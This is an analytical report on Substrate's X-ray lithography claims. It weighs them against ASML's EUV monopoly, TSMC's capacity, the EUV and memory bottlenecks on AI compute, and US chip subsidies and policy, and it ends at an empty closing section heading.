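# Substrate and the politics of AI compute: ASML, US chip policy and China

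## Why do advanced AI chips depend on ASML and TSMC?

In October 2025, Substrate, a San Francisco startup led by James Proud, announced a machine for printing computer chips with X-rays and a plan to use it to make advanced chips in its own American factories. It wants to displace ASML and TSMC. ASML, a Dutch manufacturer, is the only company that sells the machines for printing the finest layers of today's chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

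### From design to package

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train or run AI models. Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, Google designs the TPU, and Amazon designs the Trainium. All three rely on TSMC, a foundry, or company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

At TSMC, a chip starts as a blank silicon wafer. Machines deposit a thin film on it and coat it with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects the pattern of one layer onto the resist, using a mask as a stencil, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film underneath. The fab (chip factory) repeats this cycle until the chip is complete. Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain, gave figures for this process in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He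 said a wafer at the "3 nm" node (the label for a manufacturing generation, not a measured size) has about 70 lithography layers, of which about 20 need ASML's most advanced machines. He put lithography at about 30% of the cost of an advanced processor.

An AI processor needs fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, into high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. One stack of the HBM in Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 accelerator, moves about 2.5 terabytes a second across 11 to 13 millimetres of chip edge. Ordinary DRAM in the same space would move 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, leaving the processor idle while it waited for data. In the last step, TSMC mounts the processor dies and memory stacks close together in one package, with a technique called CoWoS that Nvidia, Google and Amazon all use.

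### How fine a line can light print?

Chipmakers measure fineness by pitch, the distance from one line to the next. Half the pitch is roughly the width of a line, and a simple formula gives the smallest half-pitch that one exposure can print:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics take in, and a wider cone carries finer detail. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the resist, the mask and the shape of the illumination. It cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure, and chipmakers already work close to that limit.

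| Type of lithography | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | k1 | Smallest half-pitch | Smallest pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | about 40 nm | about 80 nm |
| EUV (extreme ultraviolet) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.33 | about 13.5 nm | about 27 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.33 | about 8 nm | about 16 nm |

The results match practice fairly well. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) puts the single-exposure limit of standard EUV at a pitch of about 28 nm. In the table, EUV's wavelength is 14 times shorter than DUV's, but the printed line is only three times finer because the aperture shrank from 1.35 to 0.33. Immersion DUV reaches its high aperture with glass lenses above a film of water. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so an EUV machine has to use mirrors in a vacuum.

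A chipmaker can print below these limits by multipatterning, or building one fine layer from several printing or etching steps. It can split a dense pattern into two sparser ones, then print and etch each in turn. It can also print a set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film, and remove the original lines. This leaves two thin walls in place of each line, which halves the pitch. Starting from the 80 nm pitch of immersion DUV, one round gives 40 nm and a second gives 20 nm. In principle, DUV machines can therefore match the pitch of the newest chips, and all of China's 7 nm capacity uses them.

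Each extra round of patterning adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, and often another mask. Patterns printed separately must also line up, and at the 2 nm node an edge can be misplaced by only a few nanometres in total. The sidewall method produces only parallel lines, so the fab must cut them to length with another mask, which must also be aligned. But Patel and colleagues point out that this method can produce smoother edges, because deposition and etching control the width of a line better than exposure does.

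TSMC uses multipatterning even with EUV because its tightest metal lines have a pitch of 23 nm, too fine for one standard exposure. High-NA machines could print these lines in one pass, but they cost up to $400 million each, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). TSMC plans to start using them only in 2030, when it expects the cost to suit mass production. The choice depends on the cost of a finished layer, so a machine with better resolution isn't always the better option.

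Patel thinks the industry might make AI chips in its older 7 nm fabs, using DUV alone, if compute (the computing power available for AI) became scarce enough, but expects the performance loss to be larger than raw arithmetic speed implies. Large models run across many chips, and data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, between neighbouring chips at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. A coarser node puts less computing on each chip, so more data has to move over the slower links. To illustrate, Patel cites a roughly 20-fold gap between two Nvidia generations, Hopper and Blackwell, in serving some large models at high speed. Nvidia made both on the same node, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows how much system design matters, and designers could use some of the same design at 7 nm.

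### Why there is only one EUV supplier

EUV lithography began in the United States. National laboratories did much of the underlying research, and a public-private consortium, EUV LLC, developed it further. ASML won the contest to license the results, partly by buying an American company, Silicon Valley Group, and then spent two decades turning them into a product. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who tell this history, acknowledge that ASML did much of the hard work but conclude that Washington let a "crown jewel" leave the country and that an American firm should have built the machines. That conclusion favors Substrate, which presents itself as the American successor to EUV and has worked with SemiAnalysis since 2022.

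The main barrier to a competitor is getting from a working EUV machine to volume production. ASML had EUV running in some form in the early 2010s, but chipmakers did not use it in volume until around 2020. The light source, which ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego, drops beads of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser until it emits light at 13.5 nm. Mirrors from the German company Zeiss, about 18 per machine by Patel's count, carry the light to the mask and on to the wafer. The mask and wafer accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity, and successive layers must still align to within about 3 nm. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and spends months rebuilding and testing it. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers. A rival would need equivalents for the critical ones,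 along with the few thousand specialists who know how to make the parts.

ASML sells only a few dozen EUV machines a year. The *Financial performance* chapter of its report records sales of 48 in 2025, including four High-NA machines, up from 44 in 2024. The company aimed for 60 or more standard machines in 2026, according to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine*. Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)* puts EUV machine sales at €8.3 billion for 2024, and ASML reports an increase of about €3.3 billion in 2025, so the 48 machines brought in about €11.6 billion, or about €240 million each. ASML is not allowed to sell any of them to China because the Dutch government withholds the export licences.

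### TSMC and Taiwan

Other companies, including Intel and Samsung, own EUV machines, but a fab also needs the skill to run thousands of steps in sequence and still get working chips at the end. Patel and colleagues judged in late 2025 that Intel had not delivered a competitive leading node in a decade and that Samsung was further behind.

TSMC earns 41% of its wafer revenue from its two newest nodes, and currently makes both only in Taiwan. *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the company's October 2026 earnings call published by 张, puts 2 nm chips at 8% of third-quarter wafer revenue and 3 nm chips at 33%. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, accounted for 68% of all revenue. TSMC is ramping up 2 nm production at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in Taiwan. Its 3 nm production outside Taiwan is due to start in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Japan in 2028.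 The balance will not change quickly, since TSMC plans to build 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad.

Dependence on TSMC extends far beyond the chip industry. SemiAnalysis estimates that seven of the largest American companies rely on its fabs in Taiwan for nearly $2 trillion of annual revenue. A war, blockade or earthquake there would cut off the supply of new accelerators, and no other foundry could take over the orders.

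### How many EUV machines does a gigawatt need?

AI companies state their plans in gigawatts of data centre power, and Patel has estimated how many EUV lithography machines each gigawatt requires. One gigawatt of Rubin accelerators takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. The 3 nm wafers need 20 EUV passes each, or 1.1 million in total, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt requires about three and a half machines running for a year. At 2025 prices, those machines cost under $1 billion, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion.

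The weak point in this estimate is the assumed machine speed. ASML rates its newest standard machine at 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model, according to the call on its 2025 results in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. At the rated speed, little more than one machine would be enough. Ratings assume a lighter exposure than the finest layers need, so the number of new machines needed is probably between one and three and a half. Patel leaves out such speed improvements for simplicity, which makes the limit look tighter than it is.

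Even on the cautious figure, fab space limited AI more than lithography did in 2026. Patel expected about 20 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States that year, which would occupy some 70 machines, and chipmakers already had 250 to 300. A data centre can be built in eight months, but a fab takes two to three years. Memory makers had built almost no fabs for several years because prices were low and they were losing money in 2023, and Patel did not expect significant new ones before late 2027 or 2028. HBM makes the shortage worse because it yields only a quarter to a third as many bits as ordinary DRAM from the same wafer area. AI companies have been outbidding phone and PC makers for memory, which accounts for about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending.

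Packaging and power have each been the bottleneck in recent years, but both proved easier to expand. CoWoS packaging is much simpler than making the chips, and data centre owners who cannot get enough electricity from the grid can install gas turbines on site.

Patel expects EUV machines to become the limit from 2028 or 2029 onwards. The forecast has output rising to a little over 100 machines a year by 2030, with about 700 installed. Those could make enough chips for 200 gigawatts of AI a year if they made nothing else, but phones, PCs and ordinary servers will also need them. If those other products took half the capacity, AI would be left with 100 gigawatts a year, which is five times the American additions of 2026 and would cost about $5 trillion to build. So EUV becomes the main limit only if spending on AI grows several times over. Companies have stated ambitions on that scale. Sam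 Altman of OpenAI has spoken of a gigawatt a week by 2030, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each want about as much. The number of machines is much more certain than whether investors will pay for all of this.

ASML has since sped up. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported in October that the company had planned 30% more capacity in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028. Starting from 60 EUV machines a year, both increases would bring output to about 100 by 2028, two years ahead of Patel's forecast. This would hardly change the total number of machines in 2030 unless output kept rising after 2028. Part of the gain comes from shorter testing and from moving research work out of the clean rooms (The Next Web, *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*), and ASML cannot repeat those savings every year.

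Orders have grown faster still. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand, and that some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Memory makers are competing with TSMC for the same EUV machines. Chen's *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* analyses an SK Hynix order for about 40 of them, nearly equal to ASML's entire 2025 output. The EUV shortage therefore looks likely to start somewhat earlier than Patel expected, and to overlap with the shortage of fab space.

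### Has TSMC built too little?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, puts much of the blame for the shortage on TSMC. In the pieces listed under Stratechery's *TSMC*, Thompson argues that the real limit on AI investment is how much this one foundry is willing to spend, which Thompson calls the "TSMC Brake", and that TSMC has admitted to investing too little. Thompson wants the AI industry to foster a competitor.

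The record gives this some support. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, a Korean report on the October call, has TSMC saying that its capacity historically grew by a mid to high single-digit percentage a year. On the same day the company raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% and left its capital budget where it was, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. (Sales also grow through higher prices and costlier chips, so the two growth rates are not strictly comparable.)

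TSMC is cautious about expanding because a fab takes years to build, and TSMC is left with an empty building if the orders then fail to appear. The chip industry takes this risk seriously after many booms and busts. In October, TSMC told analysts that it was planning prudently for 2027 because rising component prices and an uncertain economy were hurting consumer markets. It also prefers steady customers. Patel reports that TSMC would rather give Amazon capacity for ordinary processors than for AI chips, because it trusts that business to last. To check AI customers' forecasts, TSMC has sent staff to American data centre sites to look at construction and power supply, and it considers whether the cloud companies can pay.

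Those checks now support Thompson. TSMC says that demand exceeds supply even after allowing for power and finance, and that supply will be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. It has budgeted a record $60–64 billion for 2026, is building nearly 20 plants and is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work. As of late 2026, the complaint therefore fits TSMC's past decisions better than its current ones. Spending more would not add much capacity quickly, because chipmaking equipment is scarce.

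This also limits what a competitor could do. If Intel or Samsung built more fabs, they would ease the shortage of fab space but would still have to wait for the same EUV machines. Only a foundry with its own lithography machines would add to the supply of both fab space and machines, and Substrate proposes to build one.

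## What has Substrate shown, and how much could it add to the supply of AI chips?

Substrate has published a few pictures of printed patterns, a short list of measurements and a plan. The brothers James and Oliver Proud founded the company in 2022 with no experience making chips, according to TechSpot. It has raised over $100 million, and a round in 2024 valued it at more than $1 billion. Its investors include Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, General Catalyst and In-Q-Tel, a government-backed nonprofit that funds defence and intelligence technology (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The money raised is a lot for a young hardware company, but it would pay for less than half a percent of a leading-edge fab, which now costs about $25 billion according to PhoneArena.

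The machine prints with X-rays, whose wavelengths are shorter than EUV's 13.5 nm. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* infers how it works from the company's brief description. An accelerator pushes electrons close to the speed of light, and a row of magnets with alternating poles makes them wiggle, so they emit intense X-rays. Polished mirrors then direct the X-rays onto the wafer. Substrate has not disclosed the wavelength, but Tom's Hardware guesses it is between 1 and 10 nm.

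MIT researchers made working devices with X-ray lithography in 1972 and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s, but the industry lost interest because ordinary lithography kept improving. Substrate's exposure tool is the size of a car, according to IO+'s *Substrate emerges from stealth to take on ASML and TSMC*. The light source may be much larger, since Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis describe an accelerator on the scale of a whole fab.

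Substrate aims for large-scale production in its own fabs by 2028 and does not intend to sell the machine to other chipmakers, according to TrendForce (2025).

The public evidence about the machine still dates from late 2025. In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that Substrate had used AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that improves code, to make its computational lithography software run several times faster. The software simulates how a pattern will print, so the speedup helps engineers try more ideas, but it does not show that the machine prints better wafers. Substrate appears to have announced no new funding, wafer results or independent tests in 2026.

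### Are the patterns fine enough for a 2 nm chip?

Patel and colleagues obtained measurements from Substrate and compared them with the requirements of a 2 nm process and with ASML's machines. The table also includes a figure from Tom's Hardware for the gap between line ends.

| Measurement | Substrate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch of parallel lines | 36 nm (12 nm lines, 24 nm spaces) | about 20–22 nm needed at 2 nm and below |
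| Gap between the ends of two lines | 13 nm | about 25 nm in one standard EUV exposure |
| Pitch of vias, the vertical connections between layers | 30 nm | tight enough for the "1 nm" node expected around 2030 |
| Overlay, or alignment error between layers | 1.6 nm or less | 0.9 nm on ASML's latest EUV machines |
| Variation in line width across the wafer | 0.25 nm | 0.7 nm on ASML's latest standard EUV machine |

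The parallel lines are Substrate's least impressive result. Their pitch is 36 nm, which is coarser than TSMC can print today, since a standard EUV machine already reaches about 28 nm in one exposure. The lines are 12 nm wide, but width is weaker evidence of resolution than pitch, because a chipmaker can thin a line by changing the exposure, while the optics limit how closely lines can sit. Patel and colleagues note that Substrate may not have been aiming for the tightest pitch. They still put the tool in the same class as High-NA EUV, and the vias and line ends partly support that judgement, but Substrate has yet to publish lines at a pitch of 20–22 nm.

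Substrate's overlay also falls short. A common rule of thumb allows an overlay error of about a tenth of the feature size, or 1.0–1.2 nm here. ASML's 0.9 nm also holds when different machines print successive layers, as happens in a busy fab. It is unclear whether Substrate's figure does.

The claim about line width would be a clear improvement on ASML if it held up. Patel and colleagues point out that 0.25 nm is finer than chipmakers can usually measure, which is a reason for caution. Tom's Hardware found the contacts in one of Substrate's images rather uneven. (Both could be true, because the figure for the whole wafer averages out variation within each small area.)

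The source of the X-rays also matters. IO+ reports demonstrations at US national laboratories and Substrate's own site in San Francisco, and Patel and colleagues write that Substrate exposed wafers "via U.S. national labs". Some of those laboratories run large accelerators that can produce X-rays. If one of them supplied the X-rays for the pictures, the pictures are evidence for Substrate's optics and wafer handling but not for a light source that a fab could run all day.

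SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate since 2022, so it is not a neutral judge, although Patel and colleagues say that the staff who wrote the technical assessment had no access to the confidential material. They call the public evidence scarce and report that their outside contacts all consider the tool genuine. They don't name those contacts, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What can't a picture of one layer show?

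A single bad layer can ruin a chip. If each of the 70 or so layers came out right 99% of the time, and failures were independent, only about half of the chips would work. At 99.9% per layer, 93% would. That difference decides whether a foundry makes money, but it can't be seen in a good image of a small area.

The machine's speed is just as uncertain. Substrate promises high throughput but gives no number to compare with ASML's 220 wafers an hour. heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* points out that Substrate also gives no absolute figures for the acceleration of its wafer stage. Tom's Hardware noticed that Substrate's description never mentions a mask, and speculates that the machine may write patterns directly onto the wafer, which is good enough for research but far too slow for mass production. If Substrate does use masks, they will have to survive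 X-rays.

Shorter wavelengths also make it harder to print both quickly and accurately. An EUV photon carries about 92 electronvolts, and a photon at 6.5 nm carries about 190. The same dose therefore contains about half as many photons, and the variation in their number from spot to spot, relative to the average, is about 1.4 times as large. Where too few photons land, a contact fails to print. Substrate could double the dose to restore the number of photons, but it would then need a source twice as bright or an exposure twice as long. More energetic photons also release electrons that travel further through the resist and blur the pattern. Existing resists are designed for EUV, so Substrate will probably have to develop its own.

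X-rays can also pass through the resist and damage what lies beneath. Patel and colleagues say even low-energy X-rays can harm the insulating layer that controls a transistor and the treated silicon around it. A fab builds the transistors first and then prints many layers of wiring on top, so every later X-ray exposure risks damaging the finished transistors. Substrate claims it can print every layer of an advanced chip with X-rays, which would save money but also maximise this risk. Pictures of lines and vias can't show whether the transistors are damaged, so Substrate would have to make transistors, expose them repeatedly and measure how they behave.

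Even with a perfect lithography machine, Substrate would still have to develop most of the chipmaking process. The latest transistors need deep, narrow trenches and etching steps that remove one material without damaging the one next to it, and better lithography helps with neither. Intel and Samsung have struggled to match TSMC even with EUV machines, which suggests that the rest of the process may be harder for a new company than the lithography.

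### The doubters

The harshest criticism comes from an analyst writing as Fox Chapel Research, whose article likened Substrate to a fraud. Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized* summarises that article, checks parts of it and includes no reply from Substrate, which does not appear to have answered the allegation in public.

Fox Chapel is right that the founders lack a background in semiconductors. James Proud's previous product, the Sense sleep tracker, raised about $2.5 million on Kickstarter and more than $50 million from investors, but reviewers found it close to useless. Fox Chapel says that Substrate shares a registered address with DC Fusion LLC, a company Tom's Hardware could find nothing about. The analyst also thinks that the laboratory photographs don't show the equipment one would expect, that the sample patterns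 are elementary and that the job advertisements make little technical sense.

None of this establishes fraud. A founder can fail with one product and succeed with another, and a secretive company has reasons to publish uninformative photographs. Substrate also gave measurements to SemiAnalysis, so the complaint that it offers no concrete numbers is too strong. But the allegation does show how much outsiders have to take Substrate's word. Reuters, as quoted by Slashdot, said it could not independently verify the company's claims about its technology. Substrate could answer most of the criticism by letting an independent laboratory measure a wafer, without revealing how its machine works.

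G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, is sceptical for more ordinary reasons. In *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, Hutcheson (2025) remarks on the press attention given to a little-known company with nothing to sell, and calls its funding the "key fact" behind the stories. Substrate was then valued at about one two-thousandth of ASML and TSMC combined. The lack of a product matters less than Hutcheson implies, because Substrate never planned to sell its machines. The point about funding is fair, since investors can value a small chance of a very large success at $1 billion.

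### How much cheaper would the wafers be?

Substrate told SemiAnalysis that its leading-edge wafers would cost 50% less than existing ones. Patel and colleagues modelled a 5 nm-class process and found a saving of only 25%, even with the most favourable assumptions. They expect a similar result at 2 nm. Their saving comes from replacing multipatterning with single exposures on a machine that costs roughly $40 million, a tenth of the price of a High-NA machine. Patel estimates that lithography makes up about 30% of the cost of a wafer, so even free lithography would save only that much, plus whatever the fab no longer spends on multipatterning's extra deposition and etching. This makes it hard to see how Substrate could reach 50% by this route alone.

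Substrate's best-known promise is to make wafers for "closer to $10,000, not $100,000" by the end of the decade. The $100,000 is its own projection of what a wafer will cost in 2030 on the industry's present path. A 2 nm wafer currently sells for about $30,000, according to PhoneArena, so $10,000 would be a cut of two-thirds from today's price. Patel and colleagues describe the goal as a tenth of the existing cost, which confuses the projected cost with the current price. Part of the cut could come from lower profits, because the $30,000 includes TSMC's margin. The rest would need a process that is cheaper at nearly every step, and Substrate has published no evidence for such a process.

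### Cheaper chips or more of them?

By a rough calculation, AI companies would gain little from a 25% discount on wafers. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest size that an ordinary lithography machine can expose, 26 by 33 mm. If two-thirds of them work, that leaves 40 dies, enough for 20 accelerators with two large processor dies each, as in Nvidia's Rubin. At $30,000 a wafer, each accelerator contains $1,500 of processor silicon, so a 25% discount would save $375 per accelerator. Cutting the wafer price to $10,000 would save $1,000 per accelerator.

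Nvidia does not publish what an accelerator costs to make, but Patel gives figures for a whole data centre. A gigawatt of Rubin takes 55,000 processor wafers, and the whole data centre costs about $50 billion. At $30,000 each, a high estimate because it is the 2 nm price, the wafers cost $1.65 billion, or 3.3% of the total. A 25% discount on them would save about $410 million, or 0.8% of the total.

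When wafers are scarce, a company should value an extra wafer far more than $7,500 off the price. Each processor wafer corresponds to about $900,000 of data centre ($50 billion divided by 55,000), and a company that can't get the wafer has to postpone all of that spending.

This only holds if processor wafers are what AI companies lack. The same gigawatt needs about three wafers of DRAM for every processor wafer, and Substrate's plans are for processors. If memory remains as scarce as it was in 2026, additional processors could not be used until more memory was available. Substrate could still help indirectly. Processor wafers account for a little over half of the EUV passes needed for each gigawatt, so making some of them with X-rays would leave more of ASML's future machines for memory makers.

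Substrate's Texas subsidiary, America's Foundry Bryan, has proposed a $10 billion plant with 2,000 employees, according to Community Impact's *Aviation, semiconductor manufacturers apply for Texas property tax breaks* (2024). If the plant made 10,000 wafers a month, with the same output per wafer as TSMC's 3 nm process, it would supply enough AI chips for about 2.2 gigawatts of capacity a year. That is a little over a tenth of the capacity that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. This would be useful, but the plant would do the work of only about four EUV machines at the speed Patel assumes, and ASML is on course to make about 100 machines a year by 2028.

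One fab would therefore barely affect the shortage of lithography machines. To ease it significantly, Substrate would have to build many fabs and equip them with dozens of X-ray machines. A price of $40 million per machine would make this much easier to finance, which is probably the main benefit of a cheap machine for AI. Whether Substrate can build the machines in quantity is unknown.

### When could the chips arrive?

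Patel and colleagues think Substrate could reach volume production by the end of the decade at best. Counting from October 2025, they allow two years to develop the process until customers can start designing chips for it, one year for design and tape-out (sending the finished design to the fab), and one year to reach volume, which gives late 2029. Substrate hopes for the first tape-outs in 2028, which makes large-scale production in the same year unlikely.

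The company's own paperwork points to a later date. CoStar's *California Firm Seeks Tax Breaks to Build Semiconductor Plant in Texas* reported that the state filing scheduled construction from late 2024 at the earliest through 2028, with the plant opening in 2030. In its application to the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts, the subsidiary said it had not applied for any permits and that its parent had only a non-binding memorandum with Texas A&M University, which owns the land. In April 2026, Construction Dive, relying on the same application, still described the location as undecided. If construction began in early 2027 and followed the original schedule, the plant would open in about 2032. Fabs usually take two to three years to build, so 2030 remains possible, but only if Substrate finds the site and the money soon.

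Delays in developing the process would set production back the most because everything else depends on it. Customers can't finish a design until they know what the fab can print and how its transistors behave. If this stage took four years instead of two, volume production would move to late 2031. Faster simulation may help, but engineers still have to run wafers through the fab and find out why they fail.

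The customer would bear more of the harm from a delay in design. AI accelerators go out of date quickly, and a chip planned for 2029 may not be worth making in 2031. A careful customer would probably have TSMC make a version too, which would mean paying to design the chip twice. That would make Substrate's discount even less important and favour large customers that can afford the second design.

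Substrate would already have paid for the building and the equipment when problems arose during the production ramp. If 30% of the dies worked instead of two-thirds, 10,000 wafers a month would yield only as many accelerators as 4,500 wafers would at the higher rate. Substrate would have to keep raising money while it fixed the process, with little revenue from chips.

By Tom's Hardware's count, EUV took 12 years to go from its first demonstration machine in 2006 to mass production in 2018. Substrate was printing patterns by early 2024, so at the same pace it would reach mass production in 2036. That is seven or eight years after Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI.

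## Where does Substrate fit in the US effort to make advanced chips at home?

Substrate wants to build its fabs in the United States. The federal government has subsidised chip factories and research there since 2022, when Congress passed the CHIPS Act to bring production into the country. At the time, American fabs made none of the world's most advanced chips. Duke University's *Betting on Made-in-America Computer Chips* puts the law's cost at $52 billion in subsidies and $24 billion in tax credits. Congress set aside about $39 billion of the subsidies for factories and $11 billion for research.

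### From grants to shares

The Biden administration mostly gave grants, such as $6.6 billion for TSMC's Arizona fabs, and paid them out as companies reached agreed milestones. The Trump administration prefers to own part of the companies it supports. In August 2025 it agreed to buy about a tenth of Intel for $8.9 billion, Manufacturing Dive reports. The government paid with awards it had already promised Intel but not yet handed over, so Intel gained less than $8.9 billion from the deal. The deal also made the government part-owner of one of Substrate's future competitors.

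The tax credit could be worth more to a new foundry than any grant. In July 2025 Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of the investment, but only for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. The credit for Substrate's proposed $10 billion plant in Texas could come to $3.5 billion, more than 30 times what the company has raised. The site was still undecided in April 2026, so Substrate will probably miss the deadline unless Congress extends it.

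The administration also uses tariffs to push companies to build in America. In August 2025 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imported chips. The tariff he imposed in January 2026 was 25%, covered a narrow set of advanced chips and exempted those for American data centres. In a trade deal the same month, Taiwanese companies pledged to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised the same amount in credit guarantees. In return, Taiwanese chipmakers that build American fabs may import a quota of chips without paying such tariffs. A high tariff could help Substrate by making chips from Taiwan more expensive, but TSMC can avoid much of it by building in Arizona.

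### The end of Natcast

Research policy changed even more. In 2023 the Biden administration had set up Natcast, a nonprofit, to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research consortium of government and industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took back $7.4 billion from it in August 2025. Zhang (2025), in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*, reports that Lutnick called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists and relied on a Justice Department opinion that its creation was illegal, since Congress had never authorised a corporation to act as an agency. (The Justice Department had informally told Biden's officials that the plan complied with the law.)

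The Commerce Department then cancelled funding for three research facilities: a design centre in California, a packaging line in Arizona and an EUV centre at Albany, New York. One former official told Zhang that the facilities would have filled the gap between small experiments in university laboratories and research on a company's production line. Substrate is now in that gap, and a shared line might have let it test some steps of its process without buying all the equipment, though it would still have had to build its own X-ray machine.

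NIST, the Commerce Department's standards and research agency, now makes the awards itself. It accepts proposals of at least $10 million until September 2029 and asks each applicant to suggest a financial return for the taxpayer. Two former officials expect the money to speed up companies' products and leave less for exploratory research. Another thinks the United States is missing its chance to create an equivalent of imec, the Belgian centre where chipmakers share the cost of early research. That criticism is persuasive for the industry as a whole, since no single company has much reason to pay for research its rivals can use. But the new rules suit a startup like Substrate better than the old ones did, because it has a product to develop and shares to offer.

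Albany got its machine despite the cancellation. New York state had committed $1 billion to expanding the complex, and on 30 November 2026 it opened what Shrestha (2026), in *NY Creates unveils latest in chips manufacturing efforts*, calls North America's first publicly owned High-NA EUV centre. The machine must still complete qualification before industry partners can use it (*Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs*, 2026). The federal plan had promised High-NA access by 2026, so the cancellation has caused little delay at Albany, but the other two facilities have no such substitute.

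### What American fabs make now

TSMC's Arizona site makes chips at 4 nm, a refinement of its 5 nm node. It began volume production there in late 2024, about two years after TSMC's fabs in Taiwan did. The gap is wider for newer nodes. TSMC has made 3 nm chips in Taiwan since late 2022, almost five years before its planned Arizona start in 2027. It began 2 nm production in Taiwan in late 2025 and has planned to make 2 nm chips at a third Arizona fab by the end of the decade.

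Arizona is one generation behind Taiwan in making AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a 4 nm process, and TSMC produced its first Arizona-made Blackwell wafer in October 2025. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, needs 3 nm, so its processors still have to come from Taiwan. TSMC has pledged $165 billion for Arizona and said in 2025 that the site would eventually hold about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nm and beyond. If TSMC follows through, the Arizona site will be far larger than anything Substrate has proposed.

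Intel makes the most advanced chips in the US. Its newest node, 18A, went into volume production in Arizona in late 2025, at about the same time as TSMC's 2 nm, but estimates of transistor density put it closer to TSMC's 3 nm than to its 2 nm. Intel at first used 18A mainly for its own processors, but a foundry needs outside customers. In July 2026 it completed a defence-backed prototype programme tied to 18A (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program*). Prototypes show that outside designers can use the process, but they use very little of a fab's capacity.

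### Substrate in Washington

Proud has presented Substrate as a national project. Gizmodo's *Chip Startup Backed by Peter Thiel and In-Q-Tel* quotes the company's website, which calls a more vertically integrated foundry the "only chance" for the United States to return to dominance in chipmaking. IO+ reported that Proud met Vice President JD Vance in March 2025 and explained how Substrate might halve the cost of chips. Thiel, whose Founders Fund backs Substrate, had earlier employed Vance and paid for much of his Senate campaign. Proud also told Reuters that Lutnick and other officials had been "engaged from the very start of the administration" (Cherney, 2025, *US startup Substrate announces chipmaking tool that it says will rival ASML*).

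Meetings are weak evidence that officials believe in the machine. In-Q-Tel's investment is somewhat stronger evidence because it involved money, though In-Q-Tel backs many young companies and its share of the $100 million is not public. The best-informed supporter is Stephen Streiffer, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and an expert on high-energy X-ray beams, who told Reuters that Substrate's people "know what they're doing". He is better placed to judge the X-rays than a foundry's costs and yields.

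The Biden administration was harder to convince. Substrate reportedly asked it for about $1 billion, ten times what the company has announced raising, and officials resisted. They reportedly worried that one fault could stop many lithography tools at once, because a single accelerator would supply X-rays to all of them.

Suppose a fab has 20 tools, each with its own light source that works 95% of the time. On average one tool is down, and the fab sends its wafers to the others. If all 20 share an accelerator that also works 95% of the time, the average loss is the same, but the whole fab stops printing for about 18 days a year. Half-finished wafers pile up, and a single long failure could delay every customer's order. A spare accelerator would cut the stoppages to about one day a year if the two failed independently, but it would add to the cost of a plant whose main selling point is being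 cheap. The officials had good reason to ask for reliability data, but the design could still work.

In October 2025 Proud told Reuters that Substrate had received no money directly from the government and that it was important for the business to be "commercially viable on its own". No federal award appears to have followed. In July 2026, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* set out $874 million for work on memory, packaging and other technologies, in exchange for minority stakes, but Substrate was not among the seven. The same office agreed to give $250 million to I-Pulse, partly for geothermal drilling technology, as Compound Semiconductor's *$250m CHIPS award for I-Pulse* reports, so a lack of money doesn't explain Substrate's absence. Substrate may not have applied, or NIST may have doubts about it.

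### Improve ASML's machines or replace them?

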